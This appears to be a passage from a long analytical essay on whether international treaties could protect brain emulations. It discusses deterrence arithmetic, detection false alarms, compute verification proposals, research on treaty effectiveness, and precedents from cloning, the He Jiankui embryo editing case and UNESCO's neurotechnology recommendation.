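The biological weapons ban may have been useful even though the Soviet Union violated it. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that weapons bans matter even when states break them. Few governments now admit to having biological weapons, and scientists can't openly say that they work on them. He accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without the convention. A similar stigma might limit the abuse of emulations, since a company that had broken the rules couldn't advertise its emulated workers or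 publish its results. It would restrain intelligence services less, because they already work in secret.

Trager also explains why the chemical weapons treaty provides for monitoring and the biological one doesn't. Governments considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield, so they cared more about whether others were cheating. States might likewise insist on inspecting projects that could produce an emulated army, but not laboratories where the only concern is harm to emulated mice.

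### How much detection is enough

A government doesn't need to be certain of being caught to be deterred. Let *G* be its gain from cheating and *P* the penalty if other states punish it. Let *p* be the chance that they detect the breach, and *r* the chance that a sanction follows once they have. The expected penalty is *p* × *r* × *P*, so cheating doesn't pay when:

*p* × *r* × *P* ≥ *G*

If *G* is 10 and *P* is 50, then *p* × *r* must be at least 10 / 50, or 0.2. Catching half of all breaches is enough if at least 40 percent of those caught lead to sanctions. If only 10 percent do, even catching every breach is not enough. The chance of escape *q* in the earlier game equals 1 − *p* × *r*.

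The Soviet programme shows why *r* deserves as much attention as *p*. By 1990 the British and American governments knew a great deal about it, but they were also negotiating with Moscow over nuclear weapons and the future of Germany, and chose quiet diplomacy. Governments could respond the same way to a powerful state that broke an emulation treaty. Shulman and Armstrong's worry that a lead could outlast punishment is another reason to expect a low *r* or a small *P*.

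The formula assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. If the other parties could take it away, a cheat would receive *G* only when it escaped, and the requirement would fall to:

*p* × *r* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*)

With the same numbers, the result is about 0.17 instead of 0.2. The difference is small, and confiscation would rarely work anyway, because nobody can take back what a government learned from an experiment.

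A project's duration matters more. Suppose other states have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project, and a 40 percent chance of punishing it if they do. A ten-year scan has a 65 percent chance of being discovered (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so *p* × *r* is about 0.26, which is enough to deter the project. For a laboratory that runs a stolen copy for one year, *p* × *r* is only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the penalty would have to rise from 50 to 250 to deter it.

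These calculations use the true chance of discovery, but a government acts on its own estimate. A leader who trusts the secret police to keep everyone quiet may cheat even when discovery is likely. Public demonstrations that inspectors can find hidden facilities would help correct such misjudgments. Secret intelligence methods can catch cheats, but they won't deter those who don't know the methods exist.

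### Why most alarms would be false

Better detection can also produce more accusations than governments can handle. A treaty might cover 1,000 data centres, 2 of which are running forbidden emulations. A remote test, perhaps based on electricity use, might flag 90 percent of the centres in breach and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others.

On average, the test flags 1.8 of the 2 guilty centres (2 × 0.9) and 49.9 of the 998 innocent ones (998 × 0.05). Fewer than 2 of these roughly 52 alarms are real, so a government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would be wrong more than 96 percent of the time.

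Most alarms would be false because breaches are rare, and a more sensitive test would barely help. Even if the test caught both guilty centres every time, about 50 of its 52 or so alarms would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would help much more, because the test would then flag only about one innocent centre.

Inspectors could instead apply a second test to the centres that failed the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 4 alarms would remain, 1.6 of them real on average. A third test on the same terms would leave 1.6 alarms, about 1.5 of them real. Each test also misses some breaches, so the chance of catching a given breach falls from 90 percent after one test to 73 percent after three.

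It is optimistic to assume that the two tests are independent, because a data centre with an unusual cooling system might fail every test that measures heat or electricity. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records or interviews with staff.

Emulation might leave a recognisable pattern in electricity use or network traffic. A brain model has to pass signals among its chips continually, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main limits on its speed. Training an AI model tends to keep the arithmetic units busier. However, running an AI model for its users is also often limited by memory, and weather forecasting involves constant communication between processors. Nobody appears to have tested whether an outsider could tell these kinds of computing apart.

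False alarms also lower *r*. After a dozen unfounded accusations, governments will hesitate to act on the next one. Someone eventually has to enter the building to confirm an alarm, and many governments will object to that even if they have nothing to hide.

### Transparency against security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this reluctance in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough monitoring to convince each side that the other is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal where a country is weak and what an enemy should attack. If trust requires more transparency than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer to stop arming.

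Suppose that country A will trust country B only if inspectors can examine at least 60 percent of B's large data centres. B refuses to open more than 40 percent because its generals think that doing so would expose their military networks. No figure satisfies both countries, even though neither is being unreasonable and B may not intend to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Iraqi government obstructed them and claimed they were spying for the United States. American intelligence did use the inspections to gather information about the Iraqi leadership's security, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country. After the 2003 invasion, investigators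 established that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years earlier. Its obstruction had looked like evidence of cheating, but a government that expects to be attacked has reasons to resist inspection even if it is not cheating.

Fears of this kind also affected the Biological Weapons Convention. States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for it. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would put its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets at risk.

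The trade-off may be worse for emulations, because inspectors would have to look inside a model to confirm what it is. The model might contain the mind of an official who knows state secrets, or of a private citizen who never agreed to let foreign inspectors read her memories. An inspector who can check the model may also be able to copy it. A treaty on research ethics could weaken emulation security unless inspectors learned only whether the laboratory had complied.

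### Checking computers without reading everything

AI developers also have secrets to protect, so researchers have been looking for ways to verify agreements on AI computing while revealing as little as possible. An emulation treaty could borrow from their proposals because emulations would run on the same kinds of chips.

Yonadav Shavit set out an early scheme for checking how AI models are trained in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would record the training process, and inspectors would choose a sample of chips and check that their snapshots matched the record. They could do this by repeating short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted and comparing the results. Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory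 onwards, so that a country couldn't do forbidden work on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers overlap so that if a state defeats one, another may still detect the breach. If three layers each had an independent 40 percent chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

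The layers of detection that rely on people would probably transfer best to emulation. An employee who has watched a laboratory hurt an emulation can report it whether the emulation runs on one chip or 20,000. But whistleblowers would need somewhere safe to go, as Pasechnik did when he had to leave his country.

Technical inspection of emulations raises difficulties that don't arise with ordinary software. A snapshot of an emulation is a complete copy of a mind at one moment, so saving snapshots for inspectors would create more files for thieves to steal. Rerunning part of the computation could be worse. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, an inspector who reran an hour of an emulation's pain to confirm a breach would cause another hour of pain. Inspectors could avoid this by checking only the settings, such as whether the pain circuits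 were switched on, or by leaving the examination to software that reported only a verdict.

The other difficulty is the number of chips involved. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, which is roughly what a human emulation would need. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty with a much lower threshold. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

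Even that limit would miss much of the research likely to come first. Based on memory figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse emulation would need 1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes, or 13 to 25 H100s, so some mouse laboratories would fall under the limit and others over it. A fly emulation would fall far below it. To cover flies, the limit would have to drop to a single graphics card, and inspectors would need access to millions of gaming computers in people's homes.

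## When a law without enforcement is only symbolic

A treaty could forbid tormenting flies, even though no government is likely to search millions of homes to enforce it. Whether such a ban would be worth having depends on the fourth premise, that rules change little without verification and enforcement.

### What makes a law symbolic

A law is symbolic when it has little effect on conduct because nobody enforces it or is able to. This can be true even of a binding treaty. Soft law is defined by its non-binding legal form, and it can still affect conduct, as when a voluntary guideline changes what laboratories do.

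| Kind of law | Legally binding? | Effect on conduct | A possible case for emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic law | Usually | Very little | No agency checks whether laboratories obey a ban on painful experiments |
| Soft law | No | Varies | Governments endorse guidelines that laboratories may ignore |
| Poorly enforced law | Yes | Some | Inspectors visit one laboratory in twenty each year |
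| Law that works by changing opinion | Either | Can be large | Researchers come to see deletion as killing and refuse to do it |

Whether a poorly enforced law is only symbolic depends on how much people gain by breaking it. Suppose inspectors catch one offender in twenty and the fine is fifty times the profit from a breach. The expected fine is then two and a half times the profit, so the ban still deters. If the profit equalled the fine, the same inspections would be almost useless.

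Soft law can be symbolic too. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel*, most informants reported no significant change in their countries' policies as a direct result of the code, both eleven months after its adoption and again after four years.

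Many legal theorists use "symbolic" as an accusation. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* defines symbolic laws as deceptive, because they can't achieve their public purpose and their real purpose stays hidden. A government that signed an emulation treaty to please voters, knowing it would never inspect a laboratory, would fit this description. This reference uses a wider definition, which also covers a government that signs sincerely and then can't find any inspectors.

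Other theorists use "symbolic" as praise. *How Law Matters* (Schwitters, 2016) discusses the Dutch scholars Bart van Klink and Willem Witteveen, who want legislators to write broad clauses and let citizens, experts and affected groups work out what the clauses require. People would then obey because the arguments had persuaded them. *Introduction: Symbolic Dimensions of Biolaw* (Poort and van Klink, 2016) explains that this approach is prominent in biolaw, the law on medical biotechnology, because legislators there often can't reach consensus. An emulation treaty in this style might require respect for an emulation's possible interests and leave neuroscientists, philosophers and laboratories to decide over time what counts as cruelty. If the treaty succeeded, it would change what laboratories do, so it wouldn't be symbolic in the sense used here.

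Schwitters doubts that persuasion alone can achieve this. A legislature's arguments carry special weight partly because formal rules give it authority and partly because it can fall back on coercion. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because no world legislature exists to coerce a laboratory that ignores it.

### What treaties have changed

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues brought together 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman said the project took ten years and that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records.

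The team sorted the treaties into six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties had measurable intended effects. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that a trade agreement also produced two of the largest social benefits, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any of the treaties, with child labour increasing in countries that joined it.

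Hoffman's team also asked whether a treaty's design mattered outside trade and finance. They compared four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement showed any promise of making treaties work better. The deterrence condition *p* × *r* × *P* ≥ *G* would predict this. Transparency raises *p*, the chance of detection, but hardly anyone has a reason to stop if *r*, the chance of a sanction, is near zero.

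Hoffman's team announced the comparison in advance in their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes a chance finding less likely. The plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties, so the result may not be only about hard sanctions.

The results warrant caution for other reasons too. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the analysis covered 53 of them, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier. Only 82 of the 224 studies were detailed enough to pool. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it shows how clearly a study detected an effect but is a poor guide to how much the effect mattered. For example, an effect of 10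 with a standard error of 10 scores 1, which is lower than the score of 2 for an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1.

The team also did not assign enforcement to treaties at random. The figures exaggerate the effect of sanctions if states add them mainly where they already intend to comply, and understate it if states add them where the temptation to cheat is strongest. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a field may show no measurable effects because researchers have studied it badly. That may be true of security, where governments keep the relevant data secret.

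### The human rights record

Human rights treaties are the nearest comparison for a treaty on emulation ethics, because both restrain what a state does inside its own borders. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that hadn't. But once Hathaway controlled for war, economic development, democracy and other influences, no treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several appeared to be associated with worse ones. The exception was full democracies, whose ratings tended to be better if they had ratified. In *Two Cheers for International Law*, an essay for general readers, Hathaway adds that countries inside and outside the Convention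 against Torture are, on average, almost indistinguishable in how much they torture.

These results don't prove that treaties cause abuse. Hathaway points out that governments with bad records may be keener to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. The article's own explanation is that a treaty both binds a state to act in a certain way and lets it announce what it stands for. When other countries reward the announcement and nobody checks the conduct, a government can easily ratify and escape pressure for reforms that would require it to give something up.

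Later research has refined this picture more than overturned it. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui described a "paradox of empty promises". They found that governments often ratify human rights treaties for appearances and sometimes behave worse afterwards, but that the growing legitimacy of human rights helps campaigners improve what governments do. Their later article *Justice Lost* mentions studies that found improvements in democracies and democratizing countries, and examines whether the treaties help people under the most repressive governments, who need them most.

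States choose which treaties to join, which can bias the estimates in all these studies. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, but argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. It may attract states that were already inclined to comply and still hold them to the rules when compliance becomes inconvenient.

The finding about democracies is the most encouraging one for emulations, but it may not apply to them. It likely holds because people in democracies can sue, vote and protest when their government ignores a treaty. Emulations could do these things only if they already had some of the rights the treaty was meant to secure.

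### Do states comply because treaties require so little?

Many international lawyers think this concern with enforcement is misplaced. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally try to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, their officials follow established rules by habit, and recalculating the costs and benefits of every commitment would take too much time. Chayes and Chayes present this tendency to comply as a working assumption, because they don't think anyone can measure overall compliance.

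They think most apparent breaches aren't deliberate. A treaty's wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or the changes it requires may take years. They would deal with these problems through consultation, technical help and better information rather than punishment. As evidence that wilful violation is rare, they cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

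Unclear terms and countries' inability to comply would both be common problems under an emulation treaty. A government accused of hurting 500 emulated mice could sincerely dispute what "suffering" means, and a poor country might have nobody able to examine a brain model. Fining either country would achieve little. Clearer definitions and a shared team of experts would help more.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that states sign undemanding treaties. They compare this to a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its music funding, and counts about as many mistakes in each. Her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, so the similar counts don't show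 that the cuts were harmless. The same objection applies to Keohane's forty cases, since a government that avoids inconvenient commitments will seldom be tempted to break the ones it makes.

Downs and colleagues look at the depth of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose twenty states ban painful experiments on emulations, and eighteen of them have no laboratory that could run one. If the other two continue their experiments, 90 percent of the parties comply even though the treaty has changed nothing.

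Deeper treaties, which require countries to change their behavior more, need stronger punishment for cheating. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 percent if they had no agreement. Cutting tariffs is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the victim of cheating can retaliate by raising its own tariff again. If countries value the next period at 0.95 times the current one, the threat of retaliating for two periods can sustain a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

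The historical evidence in the article fits the model fairly well. As trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, states also made it much harder for a country that lost a dispute to block retaliation. The ambitious naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s had no comparable means of enforcement, and several of them broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, which is hard to blame on ambiguous wording or a lack of expertise. American officials knew about or suspected some of the violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding.

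Some arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were shallower than they look, because the collapse of Soviet power would have reduced the arsenals anyway. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if every apparent counterexample is reinterpreted as shallow.

The two sides disagree less about emulations than they first appear to. A rule that laboratories must give emulated mice virtual painkillers would be a small burden for most of them, and consultation might be enough to secure compliance. A ban on copying and deleting emulated workers could be very deep if emulations were the best workers available, but it would become shallow if AI did the same work more cheaply, even if its text stayed the same. The fourth premise is therefore strongest where compliance is burdensome.

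A treaty can also require too little for compliance to matter. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. Laboratories could likewise obey every rule on virtual painkillers and still cause emulations great distress through confinement or fear.

### Can anyone trust the enforcers?

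Adding enforcement solves the problem only if the enforcers do their job. Chomanski imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will always carry a device with which Balthasar can alter its moods and intelligence, or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone in his world were perfectly just, but he should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Appointing an inspector in the cruel world wouldn't help, because the inspector would enjoy cruelty too.

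Real people fall somewhere in between, including the officials who would license laboratories, monitor them and punish offenders. Like the scientists they would supervise, these officials may put their own interests first or know too little to help. Chomanski asks why anyone who distrusts the makers of emulations should trust the officials, and he supports his doubts with the record of three existing systems.

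Research ethics boards review proposed experiments before they begin. Chomanski cites one scholar who is very critical of the boards' record and several others who report that nobody has workable criteria for judging how well they protect research subjects. Without such criteria, the boards may be effective, but their value is unknown. A government that simply extended their authority to brain models would therefore have no good evidence that this protected anyone.

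On child protection, Chomanski reports that a number of studies found no effect of mandatory reporting and official investigations on children's wellbeing. Agencies usually investigate families in which something already seems wrong, so a fair comparison group is hard to find, as it is for countries that ratify treaties. The studies also can't show how children would fare if abusive parents had no agency to fear. Chomanski's claim that some agents abuse their power rests on anecdotes from a group that campaigns for parents' rights.

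The US Animal Welfare Act is better evidence. Besides the laboratory rats and mice already mentioned, the act excludes farm animals. Some legal scholars argue that officials enforce even its existing provisions too weakly, and another argues that the act harms animals overall. Unlike the industries that use them, animals can't lobby. Legislators could likewise exclude emulated animals from protection, and officials could enforce any protections they do get too weakly.

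These arguments suggest that a protection agency may achieve much less than its founders hope. They don't show that enforcers are as dangerous as the people they restrain. Both are fallible, but a laboratory director may profit from deleting an emulation after every experiment, whereas an inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing from the deletion. Outside supervision is also more necessary because, as Chomanski himself observes, makers of emulations probably won't feel the bond with them that parents usually feel with their children.

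Chomanski's argument is stronger between states than within one. Under most treaties the parties have to enforce the rules against each other, and a government with its own secret emulation programme has strong reason not to enforce them against a rival. He also doubts that voters would correct this. Most voters know little about far more familiar policies, and learning how an agency treats emulations would take effort for the sake of beings that many of them don't regard as real.

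### Victims who may not be able to complain

A human rights system depends heavily on people who come forward, such as survivors who testify, relatives who ask where someone has gone, and exiles who talk to journalists. An emulated mouse couldn't file a complaint, and even an emulation that could might have no connection to the outside world except through the company that runs it. The company could pause it before it finished complaining or edit it until it no longer wanted to object.

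Deletion makes this worse because it can remove the victim and the evidence together. A murdered prisoner leaves a body, a family and usually some official record, but an emulation that a laboratory runs for a day and then deletes may leave only a line in a log that the laboratory controls. If the surgeon's thousand copies had been deleted before anyone heard of them, the original surgeon in country A would have had no reason to ask about them.

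Many emulations would also have no state to represent them. Governments traditionally defend their own citizens abroad, and country A might do so for the surgeon. But it might not recognise the copies as citizens, and country C regards them as software. An emulation like Emma, built from thousands of people's scans, would have an even weaker claim on any government.

Hathaway notes that human rights law already lacks the pressures that keep other agreements working. A state that mistreats its own citizens doesn't directly harm other states, which gain nothing by mistreating their own citizens in return. Abused emulations may not even have the power to resist at home. Complaint procedures haven't made treaties measurably more effective where the victims are human, so a treaty that relied on emulations to report their own abuse would be unlikely to work.

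### What an unenforced ban could still do

The best case for passing such a law anyway starts with its effect on people who work in laboratories. Schwitters describes signal effects, in which a clear rule changes behaviour even though people accept it only half-heartedly and expect no punishment. They may take the rule as a sign of what most others do. A precise instruction, such as "switch off the pain circuits before any test of injury", should work better here than a general duty to respect emulated minds, because a technician needs to know which setting to change. The broad clauses that van Klink and Witteveen recommend may suit a long discussion among experts.

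A law would also help someone who wanted to report abuse. Without one, a company running emulations in pain would be acting lawfully, and could present an employee's disclosure as a breach of confidentiality. A law would let the employee point to a rule that the government had accepted. Schwitters calls it second-order enforcement when citizens hold one another to a norm. This doesn't require an inspectorate, but someone has to see what is going on, which is more likely in a laboratory with fifty staff than in a hobbyist's home.

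Public commitments can become more useful with time. Hathaway, despite the discouraging statistics, allows that activists may use them to win gradual improvements that the data don't capture. Trager similarly argues that a weapons ban can make the weapons shameful even if it is widely violated. Hoffman's team found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. If so, talks on emulation could do some good even if the resulting text had no sanctions.

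States can also strengthen a weak treaty later. Chayes and Chayes defend vague first agreements because they may lead to more serious attention to a problem. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, added a protocol against illicit trade in 2012, which came into force in 2018, and Uruguay relied on the convention when it defended its tobacco controls before a tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. But negotiations are expensive, and the benefits arrive late. Health ministries and organised campaigners also supported tobacco control in many countries. Emulations would need similar allies, but the few hundred people who now work on emulation are mostly trying to develop the technology.

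### The risk of false assurance

An ineffective law can be worse than none if people rely on it. Hathaway's account of human rights treaties suggests that after a government ratifies an agreement on brain emulation, its critics could turn to other problems while laboratories carry on as before. Supporters of a ban on emulated suffering may also be unwilling to accept that it is failing. Schwitters observes that people who favour a ban on euthanasia to show where they stand won't easily change their minds when they learn that the ban has driven the practice into hiding.

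False assurance could also increase the number of victims. Suppose that without a treaty 100 people agree to a brain scan and thieves steal 10 percent of the files, or 10 minds. States then sign a treaty with no inspectors. A few careless companies improve their security out of shame, and the rate of theft falls to 5 percent. But many more people now believe scanning is safe because of the treaty, and 1,000 agree to it. Thieves now steal 50 minds. The treaty has worked by the usual measure, since each scan is half as likely to be stolen, but five times as many people have lost control of a copy of themselves.

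The numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way if the treaty frightened people by drawing attention to theft. Governments could reduce the danger by stating that nobody yet checks compliance. A volunteer who read that might decide to wait. But governments often sign such treaties for the credit, and they would get less of it if they included that warning.

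## What rules on cloning, genome editing and brain technology show

Governments have already adopted rules on human cloning, edited embryos and devices that read the brain, though many of these rules are not enforced. They all deal with research that may create or alter a being whose status people dispute, but none is a treaty on emulation. Useful questions about each are what it forbids, whom it binds, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and whether its wording would cover an emulation.

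### A cloning treaty that became a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning, which means producing a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Almost every government opposed the practice. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) explains that the two countries left out research cloning because they didn't think a wider ban was achievable. In research cloning, scientists clone an embryo to obtain stem cells and never implant it.

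Many other governments still wanted the wider ban, and Costa Rica submitted a draft treaty against all human cloning. The United Nations' official history, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, lists 45 sponsors of a resolution for the wider ban, including the United States, Italy and Spain. Fourteen states, among them Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a rival text that would have let each country decide about research cloning. In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to put off the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79.

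A year later Italy proposed a declaration in place of both treaty texts. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. France and Germany had started the process together, but Germany voted in favour and France against. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2017) describes the three and a half years of talks as intense and emotionally charged.

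The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting "human life". In the final dispute over the text, opponents feared that "human life" included embryos, which would make the declaration a call for a total ban. Britain's representative called it a "weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect British support for stem cell research (United Nations, 2005). South Korea and India also said their policies would stay the same. South Africa, which abstained, argued that research cloning protects human life and is therefore consistent with the declaration.

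So every government could carry on as before. The declaration asks states to pass national laws "without delay", but it names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalties.

Even so, the ban on reproductive cloning has held, as far as anyone has confirmed. The declaration probably had little to do with this. Britain had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and Canada's representative told the Assembly that it was already illegal there. Cloning primates also proved very difficult. Scientists in Shanghai didn't announce the first monkeys cloned from body cells until 2018, after most of their attempts had failed. And cloning offers most people nothing they couldn't get more safely from ordinary fertility treatment.

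Research cloning continued, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then the dispute was much less urgent, because the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka had found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones. His method reduced the demand for cloned embryos more than diplomacy did. Cheap AI might one day reduce the demand for emulated workers in a similar way.

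Singapore's representative complained during the negotiations that the original plan, which everyone had agreed on, had been "hijacked". The same could happen to a treaty on emulation. Governments might agree that nobody may run a copy of a person without that person's consent. But they could lose even that rule if one group insisted that the treaty also recognise emulations as persons, and another that it ban emulation altogether.

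Supporters such as Nigeria and Libya called the declaration a step towards a convention. No convention has followed in more than twenty years, which counts against Chayes and Chayes's hope that vague first agreements lead to more serious ones.

The declaration's wording would almost certainly not cover brain emulations. Copying a mind resembles cloning in the everyday sense, but the declaration is about the life sciences, and copying an emulation duplicates a computer file without cloning any cells.

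### He Jiankui and the edited twins

The declaration also asked states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity. Thirteen years later, in November 2018, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth in China of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to prevent a father from passing the virus to his children.

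The experiment went against several norms. In 2003 China's health ministry had told fertility clinics not to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, though without attaching a criminal penalty. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty of 1997, forbids changes to the genes that people pass on to their descendants, but China has not ratified it and so is not bound by it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted, had called it irresponsible to go ahead with such an experiment before the method was safe and had broad public support.

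He Jiankui got around local checks by deception. Chinese investigators reported that he had raised the money himself, forged an ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of volunteers with HIV. He had taken unpaid leave from his university. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none made the plans public.

A reporter from MIT Technology Review uncovered the secret experiment by finding it in a public register of clinical trials. Medical journals generally refuse to publish unregistered trials, so the scientist had a reason to register his if he wanted recognition. He also planned to announce the twins' birth himself.

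No international body punished him. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because Chinese law did not specifically make embryo editing a crime. No journal published his paper on the twins.

The breach led to stronger rules. Since 2021 anyone in China who implants an edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison. The World Health Organization's recommendations, published the same year, included an international registry and a way to report suspected illegal work. Apart from a third child from He Jiankui's experiment, no other case appears to have come to light. But commercial interest has returned. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million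 to study whether embryos can be edited safely.

The rules on cloning and genome editing concern embryos and genes, so they wouldn't cover an emulation. He Jiankui's embryo editing came to light because he wanted fame, needed a fertility clinic and produced children who were themselves evidence. An abusive emulation project might not come to light in the same way, because a company with a stolen brain scan would avoid publicity, need no clinic and be able to delete the evidence.

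Some scientists knew about the experiment and stayed silent, which is also discouraging because it shows that a secret can reach many people in a field without reaching the authorities. But China's punishment of the scientist responsible shows that a government may act against its own citizen without a treaty requiring it. The experiment had embarrassed China abroad and brought it no advantage, so it is unclear whether a Chinese court would have been as strict with a project that had made the country richer.

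### UNESCO's rules for brain technology

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025. It covers technology that reads or alters the nervous system, from headbands that measure brain waves to implants that treat Parkinson's disease. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. Several other non-binding instruments already existed. According to *Cognitive frontiers* (Radu, 2025), 39 countries have adhered to a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but no binding international framework on neurotechnology exists.

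According to a guide published in January 2026 by three of UNESCO's national commissions, the recommendation calls on governments to require explicit consent, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects, changes or shares neural data, except in a life-threatening emergency. Under the recommendation, employers should use neurotechnology only on workers who have actively agreed to it, and no one should use it for social control. The recommendation also calls for common cybersecurity standards, which makes it the only one of these texts clearly relevant to emulation security.

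Whether it would apply to an emulation depends on the stage of the work. The guide defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, and its definition of neural data includes information about the nervous system's structure. A machine that scans a human brain would plausibly meet the first definition, and a human connectome would meet the second. A thief who copied the retired surgeon's scan from the institute in country B would therefore violate the principles that B had endorsed.

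The running emulation would have much less protection. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) stated that it "focuses on humans only", while acknowledging that important considerations apply to animals in research. The surgeon's emulation has no biological nervous system, so under these definitions it would be her data rather than a person, and only her consent would count.

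The usual remedy for misused data is deletion. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. Chile had amended its constitution two years earlier to protect brain activity and the data drawn from it, and Radu calls the judgment a landmark. Deletion is a good remedy for a recording of brain waves, but if the data were a running emulation, the same order could kill the being that most needed the court's protection. UNESCO's 2024 draft contained a similar rule for workplaces, which required employers to delete all of a departing employee's neural records or release the data to the employee. A company that had emulated a departing engineer would have had to erase the emulation or hand it over to the engineer.

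The data approach may also fail if the scan destroys the brain. The European Union's general data protection law doesn't apply to the dead, although member states can pass their own rules. Some emulations could therefore lack even this indirect protection from the time they first run.

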